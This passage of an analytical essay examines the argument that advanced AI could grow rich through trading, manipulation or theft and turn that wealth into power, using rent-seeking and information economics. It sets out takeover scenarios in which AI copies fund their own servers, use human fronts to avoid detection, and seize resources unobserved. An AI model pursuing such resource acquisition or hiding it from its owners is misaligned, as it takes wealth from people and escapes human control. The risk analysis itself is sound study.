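# How advanced AI could gain wealth by exploiting markets, and what economics says about it

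## The argument and the economic terms it uses

Many accounts of how advanced AI could become dangerous include a step in which an AI system gets rich. It trades better than anyone else, finds a way around the rules, or steals, then spends the money on computers, property and human help. Writers on AI risk tend to give this step a line or two in a longer story about power. Whether anyone can make money in these ways, and how much, is an older question in economics.

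Computers already trade on a large scale. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, notes that automated systems with huge financial resources already make decisions by themselves, and that these sometimes go wrong and set off sudden market crashes. The argument here concerns AI agents, which are more general than those programs. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. The argument has four premises.

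1. A sufficiently capable AI system could earn far more than other participants in the market.
2. It could do so without producing much of value.
3. Whoever holds the gains could keep and reinvest them until they are large.
4. Money on that scale buys control over real resources and over people.

The argument concludes that skill in markets could turn into power over the world outside them. That conclusion could hold without the claim about producing little of value, since a system that grew rich by selling a cure for malaria would have just as much to spend. The claim matters because wealth gained by out-trading or robbing people grows at their expense and doesn't need the kind of consent that sales do. A company that sells things has to keep finding customers who expect to be better off for buying, and they can walk away.

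### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the sixth chapter, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help a system take control of the world. One is economic productivity, which the system could use to make money to fund the takeover. Another is hacking, partly because it would let the system steal money and hardware. The other four are strategy, social manipulation, technology research and the ability to improve its own intelligence. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so a system that only traded better than the best hedge fund (a private investment fund for wealthy clients) would not qualify.

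In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky recaps Bostrom's list and describes the economic item as the ability to quickly generate vast wealth controlled by the AI system or any human allies. Karnofsky then argues that the danger would remain even if AI systems had no superpowers and were only about as capable as people. He assumes that training the first such system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each.

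Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid professional, such as a quantitative trader, who trades using mathematical models. The copies earn money and use it to rent more computers, which run more copies. This loop is the premise about reinvestment in its simplest form. Karnofsky says it is hard to know how quickly this would happen, and he offers his numbers as a simplified illustration, with human-level AI arriving around 2036. In his scenario, the copies spend their money on property and servers that nobody can shut down, then on factories and weapons. He suggests that the early stages might look from the outside like some people renting servers to run quantitative finance strategies.

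*The Awakening Marketplace*, an undated essay by Tim Tyler, gives trading a more central role. Tyler describes money as a single quantity that in effect controls who gets access to resources, and expects machines to pursue it for the same reason people do. As evidence, Tyler cites James Simons, who used computers to trade and earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007, or about $6 billion in three years. Simons did this with the software of the time, and the step from there to a superintelligent trader is Tyler's own. Tyler imagines the whole market "waking up" as machines gradually replace human traders in a network that spans many countries, and prefers this to a government or military AI because a distributed technology may be less likely to serve only a tiny minority. Tyler's fear is that a system with the sole aim of creating wealth might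 take over the World Bank and print dollars, which would create very little of value.

Readers of the reading group's summary argued about the trading version in the comments. One feared that a system could gather trillions and give its "masters" significant power, though not world domination. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before it tolerated such a dominant trader. Someone else compared the trader with an AI that ran a shipping business, and a further comment called the shipping AI the greater concern because it would know how to deal with the physical world. The summary also quotes a more general doubt from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questions whether a large gain in intelligence has to bring a large gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to be to people what people are to mice, but Davis asks what follows if the better comparison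 is an elephant and a mouse.

The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek wealth goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, explains that more space, time, energy and matter let a system achieve almost any goal more fully.

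Let V(r) be the best result a system can expect, judged by its own goal, when it has resources r. V never falls as r grows, because the system can leave any surplus unused, and for most goals it rises. Getting an extra amount d is worthwhile whenever V(r + d) − V(r) is greater than what the system loses, by the same measure, in getting it. The particular goal hardly matters. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. If its goal gives no weight to harming other people, that harm doesn't count as a loss, and breaking into computers or robbing banks may be the best way to get these resources. Getting resources early also helps, because the system can use them for longer.

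In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepts the idea but objects to the word "drive", noting that people have no "drive" to fill in their tax returns, though most have good reason to. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This can be true even of a modest goal. For example, a system that has to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that there really are 32. But Bostrom adds that agents competing with others of similar powers may find that acquiring more resources is not worth the effort, an exception that is relevant to markets.

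*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model to show what an AI would have to do to turn small resources into large ones. The AI in the model wants only paperclips, not power for its own sake, but power lets an agent take everything that weaker agents hold. The AI therefore has to start with the weakest agents, from whom it can take at no cost, and invest what it gets in the means of taking from somewhat stronger ones. Those means range from cleverer ways of trading to violence.

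### Who holds the money

The four premises don't specify who ends up with the gains, which could be the AI system, the firm that owns it, or a person who directs it. The important question is who decides how the money is spent, and that may not be the account holder.

If the system decides, people lose control over a growing pool of resources and what it is used for. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists gaining access to financial resources as an example of unintended power-seeking, alongside hacking, making backup copies and resisting shutdown. Carlsmith adds that not all such behaviour would be particularly harmful, and that training will presumably select against the kinds people can observe. An owner would have trouble checking for the kinds they can't. Hadfield's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that machine learning routinely leaves an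 agent's goals opaque, so even when an agent is clearly optimizing something, nobody can be sure what it is.

An AI system might also accumulate wealth openly. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses corporations that AI systems would run and accepts that successful ones will accumulate resources. It responds to the worry about an AI oligarchy by arguing that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate.

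One worry is that wealth will become concentrated in firms whose AI systems do exactly as they are told. In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025), the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine jokes that the generic AI business model is to build a superintelligence, ask it how to make money, and do that. His guesses at its answer include internet advertising, buying up pest-control companies, and stealing everyone's cryptocurrency. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which richer firms and individuals buy more capable agents, which find more loopholes and extract more income from their owners' position, and that income pays for even better agents.

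According to one anonymous comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, people with more capital than they can usefully reinvest tend to buy physical assets such as land and mines, and the rising prices shut out poorer buyers. Carvalho (2025) explores a more severe possibility, that AI as capable as people concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme one, and thinks that fear of malicious superintelligence has drawn attention away from dangers of this sort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that AI can shift power between people while working as its operators intend, but holds that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe. Somebody would still have to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available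 means of correction fail.

So far, the person who directs an AI system has been a smaller investor. 凤凰网's *散户的外挂来了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Joel Rieger, a 50-year-old former software sales executive in Los Angeles who used Anthropic's model Claude to build an options-trading program. An earlier attempt, with a small part of his money, lost 25 per cent. He then changed the method and the strategy, and by his own account the program was up about 14 per cent for the year by August 2026. He gives it about 5 per cent of his portfolio and checks its logs every day because, he says, AI often makes mistakes and sounds confident regardless. At this size the dangers are ordinary. He could lose his savings, or thousands of people like him could rely on similar models and rush into and out of the same trades together. The worry grows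 with the sum, because one individual with a very large fortune and software in place of staff would need few other people to agree to a plan, and few people would be in a position to refuse to carry it out.

These cases can overlap. In the Cold Takes scenario, human allies of an AI system follow its instructions for making money, then rent servers and acquire property for it. A person is the nominal owner, but the system makes the decisions, and the authorities would find this arrangement hard to detect.

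### An order book and the terms that go with it

For each share it lists, an exchange keeps a record of standing offers to buy and to sell at stated prices. Traders call this the order book. A small one, for a made-up company, might look like this:

| Offers to buy | Price | Offers to sell |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.10 | 300 shares |
| | $10.04 | 200 shares |
| | $10.02 | 100 shares |
| 100 shares | $9.98 | |
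| 200 shares | $9.96 | |
| 300 shares | $9.90 | |

Anyone who wants to buy a share right now pays at least $10.02, and anyone who wants to sell one gets at most $9.98. This four-cent gap is the **bid-ask spread**. Traders often state such gaps in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent. Four cents on a ten-dollar share is 40 basis points.

Suppose the two best offers come from a **market maker**, a trader who stands ready to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices. One customer sells 100 shares to her at $9.98, another buys 100 from her at $10.02, and she earns $4. Her **profit** is that $4 minus her costs, which include fees, equipment and her losses when the price falls while she is holding shares.

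**Economic rent** is income above what was needed to bring a resource into use. Suppose the market maker needs one cent a share to cover all her costs and risks and stay in business. If rivals can undercut her, the spread will tend to shrink towards one cent. If an exchange rule stops anyone else from quoting prices, she can keep charging four cents, and three of them are rent. Her extra income comes from the rule, since she does the same work as before. Economists use the term rent-seeking for spending resources to capture existing wealth in ways like this instead of creating more.

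Now suppose a fund wants to buy 600 shares at once. It gets 100 at $10.02, 200 at $10.04 and the last 300 at $10.10, and pays $6,040, or about $10.07 a share. The fund's own order has pushed the price up, an effect called **price impact**. If the fund sold all 600 shares to the standing buyers a second later, it would get back $5,960, a loss of $80, even though nothing about the company had changed.

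**Arbitrage** means buying and selling equivalent assets at different prices to gain from the difference. If one exchange has 100 shares on sale at $10.02 and another has a standing offer to buy 100 of the same shares at $10.05, a trader can buy them on the first, sell them on the second and keep $3 before fees. The trader has to see both order books and act before the gap closes, but doesn't need an opinion about the company.

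An investor's **excess return** is the part of their return above what the rest of the market earns. A fund that gains 11 per cent in a year when the rest of the market gains 8 has an excess return of three percentage points. Its clients could have earned the other eight by buying a little of everything. Likewise, only the part of Rieger's 14 per cent above the market's rise is evidence about his program.

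### Four routes to the money

80,000 Hours lists several ways an advanced AI system could gain money: stealing (for example, by hacking), excelling at investing or high-speed trading, developing and selling products and services, and gaining influence over wealthy people, organisations or other AI systems. Selling products falls outside this argument because the customer gets something for the money. Influence over a rich person also falls outside it, because it only gives the system a say in how existing money is spent. That leaves theft and trading. Splitting trading into speed and foresight, and adding manipulation, gives four routes.

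Faster trading means reacting to public news before others can, for instance by buying the 100 shares at $10.02 just before the market maker, who has seen the same good news, withdraws her offer. Better prediction means judging more accurately than other traders what an asset will be worth later, and buying or selling before its price reaches that value. Manipulation means deliberately moving prices or misleading other traders, say by posting large offers to buy, waiting for others to raise theirs, selling to them and cancelling the original offers. Theft means taking assets without the owner's consent, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in the software that holds them, and it doesn't require a trade.

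## Earning by producing and earning by taking

The second premise, that an AI system could get rich without producing much of value, requires a way to distinguish between income from making things and income from taking them. Theft is clearly taking, but a fast trader may do some of each, and so may a company that sues a competitor or hires a lobbyist.

Rent-seeking means using scarce resources, such as working hours, skill and computers, to win or keep income at other people's expense without adding to total output. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) explains it in terms of transfers, which move wealth from one person to another without producing anything new. A transfer becomes a cost to society when people spend real resources to capture it.

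Ordinary profit doesn't fit this definition. A baker who sells a $3 loaf that cost $2 to make is a dollar better off, and so is a customer who would have paid $4. Monopoly profit is a rent because it comes from the absence of rivals, but collecting it is not in itself rent-seeking. A firm that happens to own the only spring in a desert collects a rent without seeking it. A firm becomes a rent-seeker as soon as it pays lobbyists to get its competitors banned. Theft is legally different from both because the owner doesn't consent, but economically it is close to rent-seeking. The stolen money still exists, so society loses only the thief's time and the victim's spending on locks.

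### What a transfer costs

Suppose competing firms sell 100 bottles of a medicine a day at $2, which is what a bottle costs to make. One firm then gets the sole right to sell it, raises the price to $3 and sells 50. The firm gains $50 a day at its customers' expense. Customers also lose the benefit of the 50 bottles they no longer buy. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, those bottles were worth an average of 50 cents more to customers than they cost, so customers lose another $25 a day.

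Before the 1960s, economists counted only the $25 as the cost of monopoly, because the $50 had merely changed hands. This method produced tiny estimates. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls figures of 0.01 and 0.07 per cent of national product for monopoly in the United States. Tullock (1967), in *The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft*, opened with the worry that younger economists were naturally concluding that monopolies and tariffs hardly mattered.

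Tullock answered by asking what the firm had paid for its monopoly. A firm that spends $99 to force out its rivals and then earns $100 reports a profit of only $1. A statistician looking at its accounts would see a nearly harmless monopoly, even though $99 worth of work went into securing it. In the medicine example, the firm would pay up to $50 a day for its privilege, and the total cost to society could reach $75.

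Part of that $99 may itself be a transfer. A bribe, for example, moves money to an official without using up any resources. Tullock's argument is about resources that do get used up, such as the hours a lawyer spends on the case, which can't go into other work.

The paper included theft because theft shows the mechanism most plainly, with the thief investing in stealing and the victim investing in stopping it. Tullock's *The Cost of Transfers* (1971) applies the same reasoning to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. Econlib, an economics reference site, explains that if stealing pays better than washing dishes, some dishwashers become thieves. Easy targets then run out and victims buy alarms and guard dogs, so the returns to theft fall until the next potential thief would do about as well washing dishes.

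An essay from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, argues that locks shouldn't be counted as waste, because buying one is a prudent way to protect property and is cheaper than a permanent police guard. That is right if there will always be thieves. But compared with a world where nobody steals, the lock is still a cost of theft. The disagreement is about which comparison to make, and it comes up again below in the discussion of AI used for defence.

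### Competing for the prize

*The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) introduced the term "rent-seeking" to economics and examines import licences in India and Turkey. When a government limits imports, the goods sell at home for far more than they cost abroad, so a licence to import them is valuable. How people compete for licences depends on how officials hand them out. If officials allot them in proportion to factory capacity, firms build capacity they don't need. If every applicant gets an equal share, too many small importers start up. If officials decide at their own discretion, firms send people to the capital, bribe officials and hire their relatives, and young people spend years on degrees for a chance to become officials.

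Krueger estimates that rents of all kinds came to 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences made up about 70 per cent of that. For Turkey in 1968, she estimates that rents from import licences alone came to about 15 per cent of national product. The Turkish figure is based on a sample of goods that cost 1,443 million lira after duties and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Krueger allows importers a 50 per cent markup for normal costs and treats the remaining 1,404 million as the value of the licences.

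Krueger also proves that, if people compete freely for the rents, the work lost to rent-seeking is worth exactly as much as the rents. Suppose a farm worker earns $10 a day, and 100 people can handle all the permitted imports, for which they collect a total of $1,500 a day. That is $15 each, so farm workers leave to seek import licences until 150 people are in the import business and their average income, counting those who get nothing, has fallen to $10. The rent is the $1,500 minus the $1,000 that the 100 necessary workers could have earned on farms, or $500 a day. The lost work is also worth $500 a day, because the 50 surplus people could have earned that much on farms.

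The proof assumes that competition for the rents is complete, and Krueger says it is difficult, if not impossible, to observe how far this is true. The Indian and Turkish figures therefore measure the value of the rents, which equals the waste only if people competed for all of them.

Competition limits how rich a rent-seeker can get. When many equally able people or AI systems compete for the same prize, together they spend about as much as it is worth, and none of them gets rich. To keep most of a rent, a seeker needs an advantage that others can't copy. Krueger notes that giving all import licences to one importer would generally leave the country with more real income than letting importers compete for them, though perhaps with a worse distribution of it. Similarly, a single dominant AI trader might waste less than many equal ones but be far more worrying.

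### Where ability goes

Capable people, or capable machines, may choose taking over making when taking is better rewarded. *Entrepreneurship* (Baumol 1990) defines entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious and creative in finding ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige. Whether this helps anyone else depends on what the "rules of the game" reward. In ancient Rome, a man of standing could get rich from land, moneylending or public office, but lost status if he went into trade. Cicero, who was known for honesty, finished his term as a provincial governor with a lawful profit of 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times the yearly income he had once said would support a life of luxury. When people use such ingenuity for rent-seeking, for example by finding a new legal trick, Baumol calls it unproductive entrepreneurship.

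Baumol's evidence consists of historical examples from Rome, China and medieval Europe, and he says that none of it comes near a formal test. His theory implies that an AI system built to earn as much as possible will do whatever the rules make most profitable. Baumol counts social disgrace among those rules. The owner of a trading program may still fear disgrace, but the program has no social standing of its own and will disregard disgrace unless someone builds that concern into its goals.

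Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, argue that the ablest people are drawn to occupations where being slightly better than the next person pays much more, and where one person's ability can spread over a large volume of business. An inventor, for example, can sell the same idea a million times, while a surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day. Rent-seeking often has both advantages. A rent-seeker can go after wealth that already exists, which is usually much larger than the part of one market that an innovator captures for a while. In speculation and some kinds of law, it is also easy to see who brought in the money and to pay them for it.

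They find that rent-seeking harms the economy in three ways. It uses up labour, acts as a tax on people who produce, and draws away people who would otherwise have improved technology. The third can slow growth permanently.

They also tried to measure the effect, using college enrolment in engineering to represent productive talent and enrolment in law to represent rent-seeking. Across 91 countries, an extra ten percentage points of students in engineering was associated with 0.5 points more annual growth between 1970 and 1985, and an extra ten points in law with 0.3 points less. The law result was too weak to distinguish from chance. It was borderline statistically significant only in the 55 countries with at least 10,000 students, after adjusting for investment, schooling, government spending and coups. With the same adjustments in the full sample, the engineering effect disappeared. This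 is weak support for the paper's conclusion that "Lawyers are indeed bad, and engineers good, for growth", and law enrolment is a crude measure of rent-seeking.

Copies of an AI system would escape the surgeon's limit in both producing and taking, so the ability to copy doesn't by itself favour taking. In the model used by Murphy and colleagues, all rent-seekers share a fixed fraction of what producers earn. Each new rent-seeker leaves less for the rest, so a million copies of an AI system that was good at taking would mostly compete with one another.

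### Hard cases

Based on this definition, one way to test an activity is to ask whether people as a whole would have more or less if nobody did it, regardless of who gains and who loses. The answer often differs between activities that look alike.

A patent suit moves money from the loser to the winner and takes a great deal of legal work. Inventors' ability to sue companies that copy them helps make inventing worthwhile, so some of that work is useful. A firm that buys up old patents to sue engineers who found the same solution independently adds nothing. Baumol has a similar difficulty with takeovers and private antitrust suits. Some are attempts to extract money or hinder a competitor, but takeovers can also remove bad managers, and it is hard to discourage the harmful uses without discouraging the useful ones.

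Lobbying for a subsidy is a clear case of rent-seeking. Lobbying to abolish an import quota uses the same methods, but if it succeeds, it eliminates the rent that the licence-seekers in Krueger's analysis were competing for.

Personalised prices are harder to judge. Suppose a seller can supply a ticket for $2 and has two possible customers, one willing to pay up to $10 and the other up to $4. If the seller has to set a single price, it earns most by charging $10 and selling one ticket. Software that works out what each customer would pay lets the seller charge $10 and $4 and sell both tickets, and the second sale creates $2 of value. Now suppose the second customer would pay $7. The best single price is then $7, at which both customers buy and the first gains $3 of benefit. With personalised prices, the seller takes that $3 but sells no extra tickets. In this case the software only moves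 money from the customer to the seller, so the cost of building it is wasted.

Traders can use the same fast cables and computers to earn by producing or by taking. A market maker who sees news sooner can withdraw outdated offers before others exploit them. This reduces the market maker's losses, so they can offer customers a smaller spread. A trader who spots a fund's large order on one exchange and races to buy up the shares on the next, to resell them to the fund at a higher price, benefits no one else. Murphy and colleagues judge that trading probably does some good by bringing prices closer to what assets are worth, but that traders' income comes mainly from those who are less astute or who have to trade.

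The second premise therefore depends on how much of an AI system's income matches something it added. That share can change with the price the system charges or the order it trades against, so naming its occupation can't settle the premise.

### A model of creating and taking

Would better technology push firms towards taking? The most direct treatment is a paper published in 2025 by Glode and Ordoñez, in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*. In their model, each of two rival firms has resources b, which can be thought of as staff. It uses s of them to create surplus and x to appropriate the other firm's, so s + x = b. Write S and X for the rival's choices. If π(s) is the surplus a firm creates and α(x) is the fraction of its rival's surplus that it manages to take, its payoff is

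π(s) · [1 − α(X)] + π(S) · α(x)

The first part is what the firm keeps of its own output, and the second is what it takes. Both functions rise with effort at a diminishing rate.

To bring in technology, let π(s) = P · y(s) and α(x) = T · a(x), where P is productivity in creating, T is productivity in taking, and both firms have the same technology. Now imagine moving one employee from creating to taking. The firm loses the part it would have kept of that person's output and gains a slightly larger share of its rival's. It has the best split when the two are equal (the first-order condition):

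P · y′(s) · [1 − T · a(X)] = P · y(S) · T · a′(x)

Here y′ and a′ are the gains in y and a from one more unit of resources. P appears on both sides and cancels. If every bakery gets ovens that are twice as good, an hour of baking yields twice as many loaves, but so does an hour of stealing from the bakery next door, so nobody has a reason to change how they spend their time. A higher T raises the right side, because taking becomes more effective, and lowers the left side, because a firm keeps less of what it makes. Both effects push resources towards taking.

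An advance that improves both activities therefore shifts effort in one direction only, even if it helps creation far more than appropriation.

Glode and Ordoñez work through a case with b = 25, y(s) = s/(1 + s) and a(x) = x/(1 + x). Let both productivities equal φ. The firms are identical, so in equilibrium X = x and S = s = b − x. Putting these into the condition and clearing the fractions gives

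(1 + x)² − φx(1 + x) = φ(b − x)(1 + b − x)

At φ = 0.5, the solution is x = 12. The left side is 169 − 78 = 91, and the right side is 0.5 × 13 × 14 = 91. Each firm's output is φ · s/(1 + s), or 0.5 × 13/14 = 0.464. Other values of φ give the following:

| Productivity φ | Resources for taking (x) | Resources for creating (s) | Output per firm | Output if taking were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
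| 0.08 | 5 | 20 | 0.076 | 0.077 |
| 0.50 | 12 | 13 | 0.464 | 0.481 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 5 | 0.817 | 0.942 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 4.2 | 0.808 | 0.962 |

As technology improves, the share of resources that firms use for taking rises from a fifth to more than four fifths. Because the firms are equally good at taking, each takes exactly as much as it loses, so neither gains from the effort. Output per firm peaks at φ of about 0.973, and better technology beyond that point makes both firms poorer.

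The fall in output is small, about 1 per cent from peak to end. If only T improved, output would fall throughout, because firms would move resources out of creating and the resources left there would be no more productive than before. A fast enough rise in P prevents the fall altogether. T can't go much above 1 in this example, because a firm can't take more than everything its rival makes, but P has no such limit. If an advance raised T from 0.5 to 0.98 and P tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, firms would still increase the resources they put into taking from 12 units to 20, but output would rise about ninefold, from 0.464 to 4.17. The numbers also depend on the chosen formula for y, under which 5 units of resources create 87 per cent as much as 25 do. If returns diminished more slowly, the same shift would reduce output much more. The shift of resources from creating to taking is a more robust result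 than the output figures.

In the model, if firms have to bid for resources, such as the talent that worried Murphy and colleagues, they will pay for what a worker can take as well as what the worker can produce. At φ = 0.5, the price of a unit is nearly 1.9 times what one more unit would add to output in an economy without taking. Glode and Ordoñez suggest that this could help explain high pay in finance.

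### When better technology favours creating

The result depends on the payoff function, and Glode and Ordoñez set out when it would reverse. For both taking and creating, technology changes how much the activity matters to a firm's profits and how much one more unit of resources achieves in it. Effort moves towards the activity for which the sum of these two proportional changes is larger.

In the basic model, better technology always moves effort towards taking, because a firm can take more when its rival produces more. This can change if firms fight over a sum that doesn't depend on anyone's output. A firm's payoff is then its own output, plus what it takes, minus what others take from it. If technology helps production more than taking in that setting, effort moves towards production. Glode and Ordoñez's lawsuit example can go either way. When damages are large enough to cost the loser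 everything it has, a more productive rival is a better target and the main result holds. When damages are a fixed sum that the loser can easily pay, a suit is worth no more against a productive rival than against a struggling one, and the result can reverse. The main result also holds for lobbying over how to divide tax revenue, because the revenue grows with the economy.

Reversal is also possible if technology improves creation but not taking. Murphy and colleagues assumed this, giving their rent-seekers no technological progress. That is a poor assumption for AI, because a system that can write software can also draft lawsuits, estimate what each customer would pay and look for large orders to trade ahead of. Glode and Ordoñez name AI among the advances that have probably helped both kinds of activity, though they don't measure by how much.

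The best reason to think AI could be an exception is that it could improve defence. Anything that makes taking harder for everyone lowers T, and firms in the model then take less and create more. If T fell from 0.98 to 0.5, each firm would move 8 of its 25 units back to creating. A patch for a security hole in widely used software would have this effect, because it would protect all the software's users at almost no cost.

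But much defence is itself a contest. In the model's high-frequency trading version, a firm's success at getting ahead of a rival's orders depends on how much more it has invested than the rival. A firm that wants only to protect itself has to match the rival's spending, and as T rises it moves resources from serving customers to defending itself. Glode and Ordoñez count this spending as waste, as Tullock did. So AI that helps defenders would reverse the result if the protection is cheap and general, but would add to the problem if every firm has to keep buying more of it to stay level. Which is more likely probably differs between markets.

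### One firm far ahead

The table describes identical firms that all receive the same advance. The argument about AI and wealth usually concerns one system that is much better than everyone else, and for that case Glode and Ordoñez have a separate and less surprising result. Give the rival its own productivities, P* and T*. The condition becomes

P · y′(s) · [1 − T* · a(X)] = P* · y(S) · T · a′(x)

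P is now on one side only. If the rival's behaviour stays fixed, a firm that gets better at either creating or taking does more of that activity. If its productivity doubles in both, its split between them doesn't change.

In the example with φ = 0.5, two equal firms each put 12 units into taking and earn 0.464. If the first firm doubles its productivity in taking while the second stays as it is, the first puts about 14.3 units into taking and earns 0.68. If it doubles its productivity in creating instead, it puts about 9.7 units into taking and earns 0.72. A much bigger lead would widen the difference, because the firm can take at most the 0.464 that its rival makes, while its own output could keep growing. A rival that expected to lose everything would also have less reason to produce.

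In this model, a system far ahead of everyone at everything would have good reason to produce things, and would lean towards taking only if its lead in taking were larger than its lead in producing. But the model includes only one rival and counts only what the two firms currently make. A trader in world markets faces millions of counterparties whose accumulated wealth is much larger than a year's output, so the limit on how much it could take, while still there, could be very high.

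## Whether financial returns track real production

A trader who learns something before everyone else can make a fortune without changing what the economy produces. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) worked out when this happens. He uses "foreknowledge" to mean early access to a fact that everyone will eventually learn, such as next year's weather.

Suppose a wheat trader hears about a poor harvest an hour before the official report. She buys 10,000 tonnes at $200 a tonne. When the report comes out, the price jumps and she sells at $260, gaining $600,000. The people who sold to her could have had $260 by waiting an hour, so they are $600,000 worse off. Her trade doesn't change the size of the harvest, and an hour is too short for anyone to plant or eat differently. If she spent $100,000 on satellite images and analysts to get the news first, she still makes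 $500,000, but society loses the other work those analysts could have done. Rivals who want to be first next time will spend more without adding any wheat.

In Hirshleifer's example, everyone in a community has 100 units of corn today. Next year each person will have 200 units if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. Nobody can store corn or plant more, but people can trade claims that pay one unit of corn next year in only one kind of weather. They think good weather is somewhat more likely, and a good-weather claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn while a bad-weather claim costs 0.5. Each person's wealth, measured in today's corn, is therefore 100 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 200.

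Now one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. He puts all his wealth into good-weather claims and gets about 667 of them. When he announces the news, the price of those claims rises to 0.5, and he is worth about 333. If someone had told the whole community at the start, prices would have changed in the same way, but everyone would still have eaten 100 units today and 200 next year. So any one member would pay a lot to be the only person with the forecast, even though the community as a whole should pay nothing for it.

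### News that arrives before planting

This result holds only if people can do nothing with the news except trade on it. Suppose the wheat trader learns months earlier, before planting, that wheat will be scarce after the next harvest. She buys 10,000 tonnes for delivery at that time, again at $200. She then has an incentive to publish what she knows, because that will raise the price. It rises to $260 while farmers can still respond. Some of them have spare land where wheat would cost $230 a tonne to grow, which they would have left empty at $200 but plant at $260. Buyers value the extra 5,000 tonnes at $30 a tonne more than it cost to grow, so the early news has created $150,000 of value.

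The trader still makes $600,000, four times the $150,000 that society gains before subtracting the cost of her research. If her research used up $100,000 worth of work, society is $50,000 better off. If it used up $400,000 worth, society is $250,000 worse off. She would have been willing to pay either amount. With 50,000 tonnes of spare capacity, and a market big enough to absorb it at the same price, society would have gained $1.5 million, far more than she did. Her profit is the same in all these cases, so nobody can work out from it which one occurred.

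Society gains only if the news becomes public. Hirshleifer adds a choice of crops to the corn example. Each person can give up one unit now to get 2.5 more units next year, but must choose between a crop that yields only in good weather and one that yields only in bad weather. At the original prices, the good-weather crop is worth 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 and the bad-weather crop is worth 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. A person who secretly knows that the weather will be good will still choose the bad-weather crop and sell the claims to it in advance to people who don't know the claims are worthless.

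Inventors can profit from foreknowledge too. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent years trying to enforce the patent, with little success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney was the first to know what the machine might do to the prices of cotton, farmland and warehouse sites, and could have bet on them. An AI system that made inventions could make similar bets, and its trading profits would then accompany a real increase in output. But the profits needn't be proportional to that increase. For example, a minor change in locomotive design could reroute a railway and greatly change land values along both routes. Hirshleifer also notes that inventors can bet only as much as they own or can raise, and that many other events could move the price of cotton in the meantime.

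### How prices affect what companies do

The farmers who planted more wheat were responding to a price, and most would never have heard of the trader's research. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices are a useful source of information, and economists have since used this idea to defend trading in general. Each trader knows a little, and their buying and selling produces a price that combines what they know.

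Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, apply this to the stock market. Most share trades pass existing shares from one investor to another, and the company gets no money from them. Bond and colleagues argue that these trades still affect production because managers, lenders, regulators and customers look at share prices when they make decisions. A manager probably knows more about the company than any single trader does, but may know less than thousands of traders together about its competitors or the state of the economy. If the share price falls after a manager announces a plan to buy another company, the manager may learn from this and cancel the deal, and they cite evidence that this happens. Share prices also matter to managers whose pay depends on them.

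A low share price can also lead to a takeover, in which managers lose their independence. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in a different paper called *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, estimate that a fall from a fairly high valuation to a fairly low one raises the chance of a takeover by 7 percentage points, which is large compared with the average chance of 6 per cent. This threat gives managers a reason to run the company well.

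But an accurate price isn't always useful. Bond and colleagues distinguish between how well a price forecasts a company's value and how much information it provides for making better decisions. They describe a model by Dow and Gorton (1997) in which managers invest in a project only if the share price gives them good news about it. If traders expect no investment, they have no reason to research the project, so the price contains no news and the managers don't invest. The price is a perfect forecast because it correctly reflects the lack of investment, but a good project may never go ahead.

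A trader who anticipates a change in the price of wheat by an hour makes the price more accurate for that hour, but no farmer can use it. If the trader is months early, the price becomes more accurate while farmers can still use it. An AI system that predicts prices well could make money either way, and its trading record would look the same.

### Why someone has to profit from information

If traders couldn't profit from research, few would do any, and managers or farmers could learn little from prices. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) turned this into a formal argument against the idea that prices fully reflect all available information.

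1. Traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is knowable in advance, and any trader can learn it by paying a cost c. Nobody can know the rest.
2. Traders who pay will buy more when the news is good and less when it is bad, which moves the price in the direction of the news.
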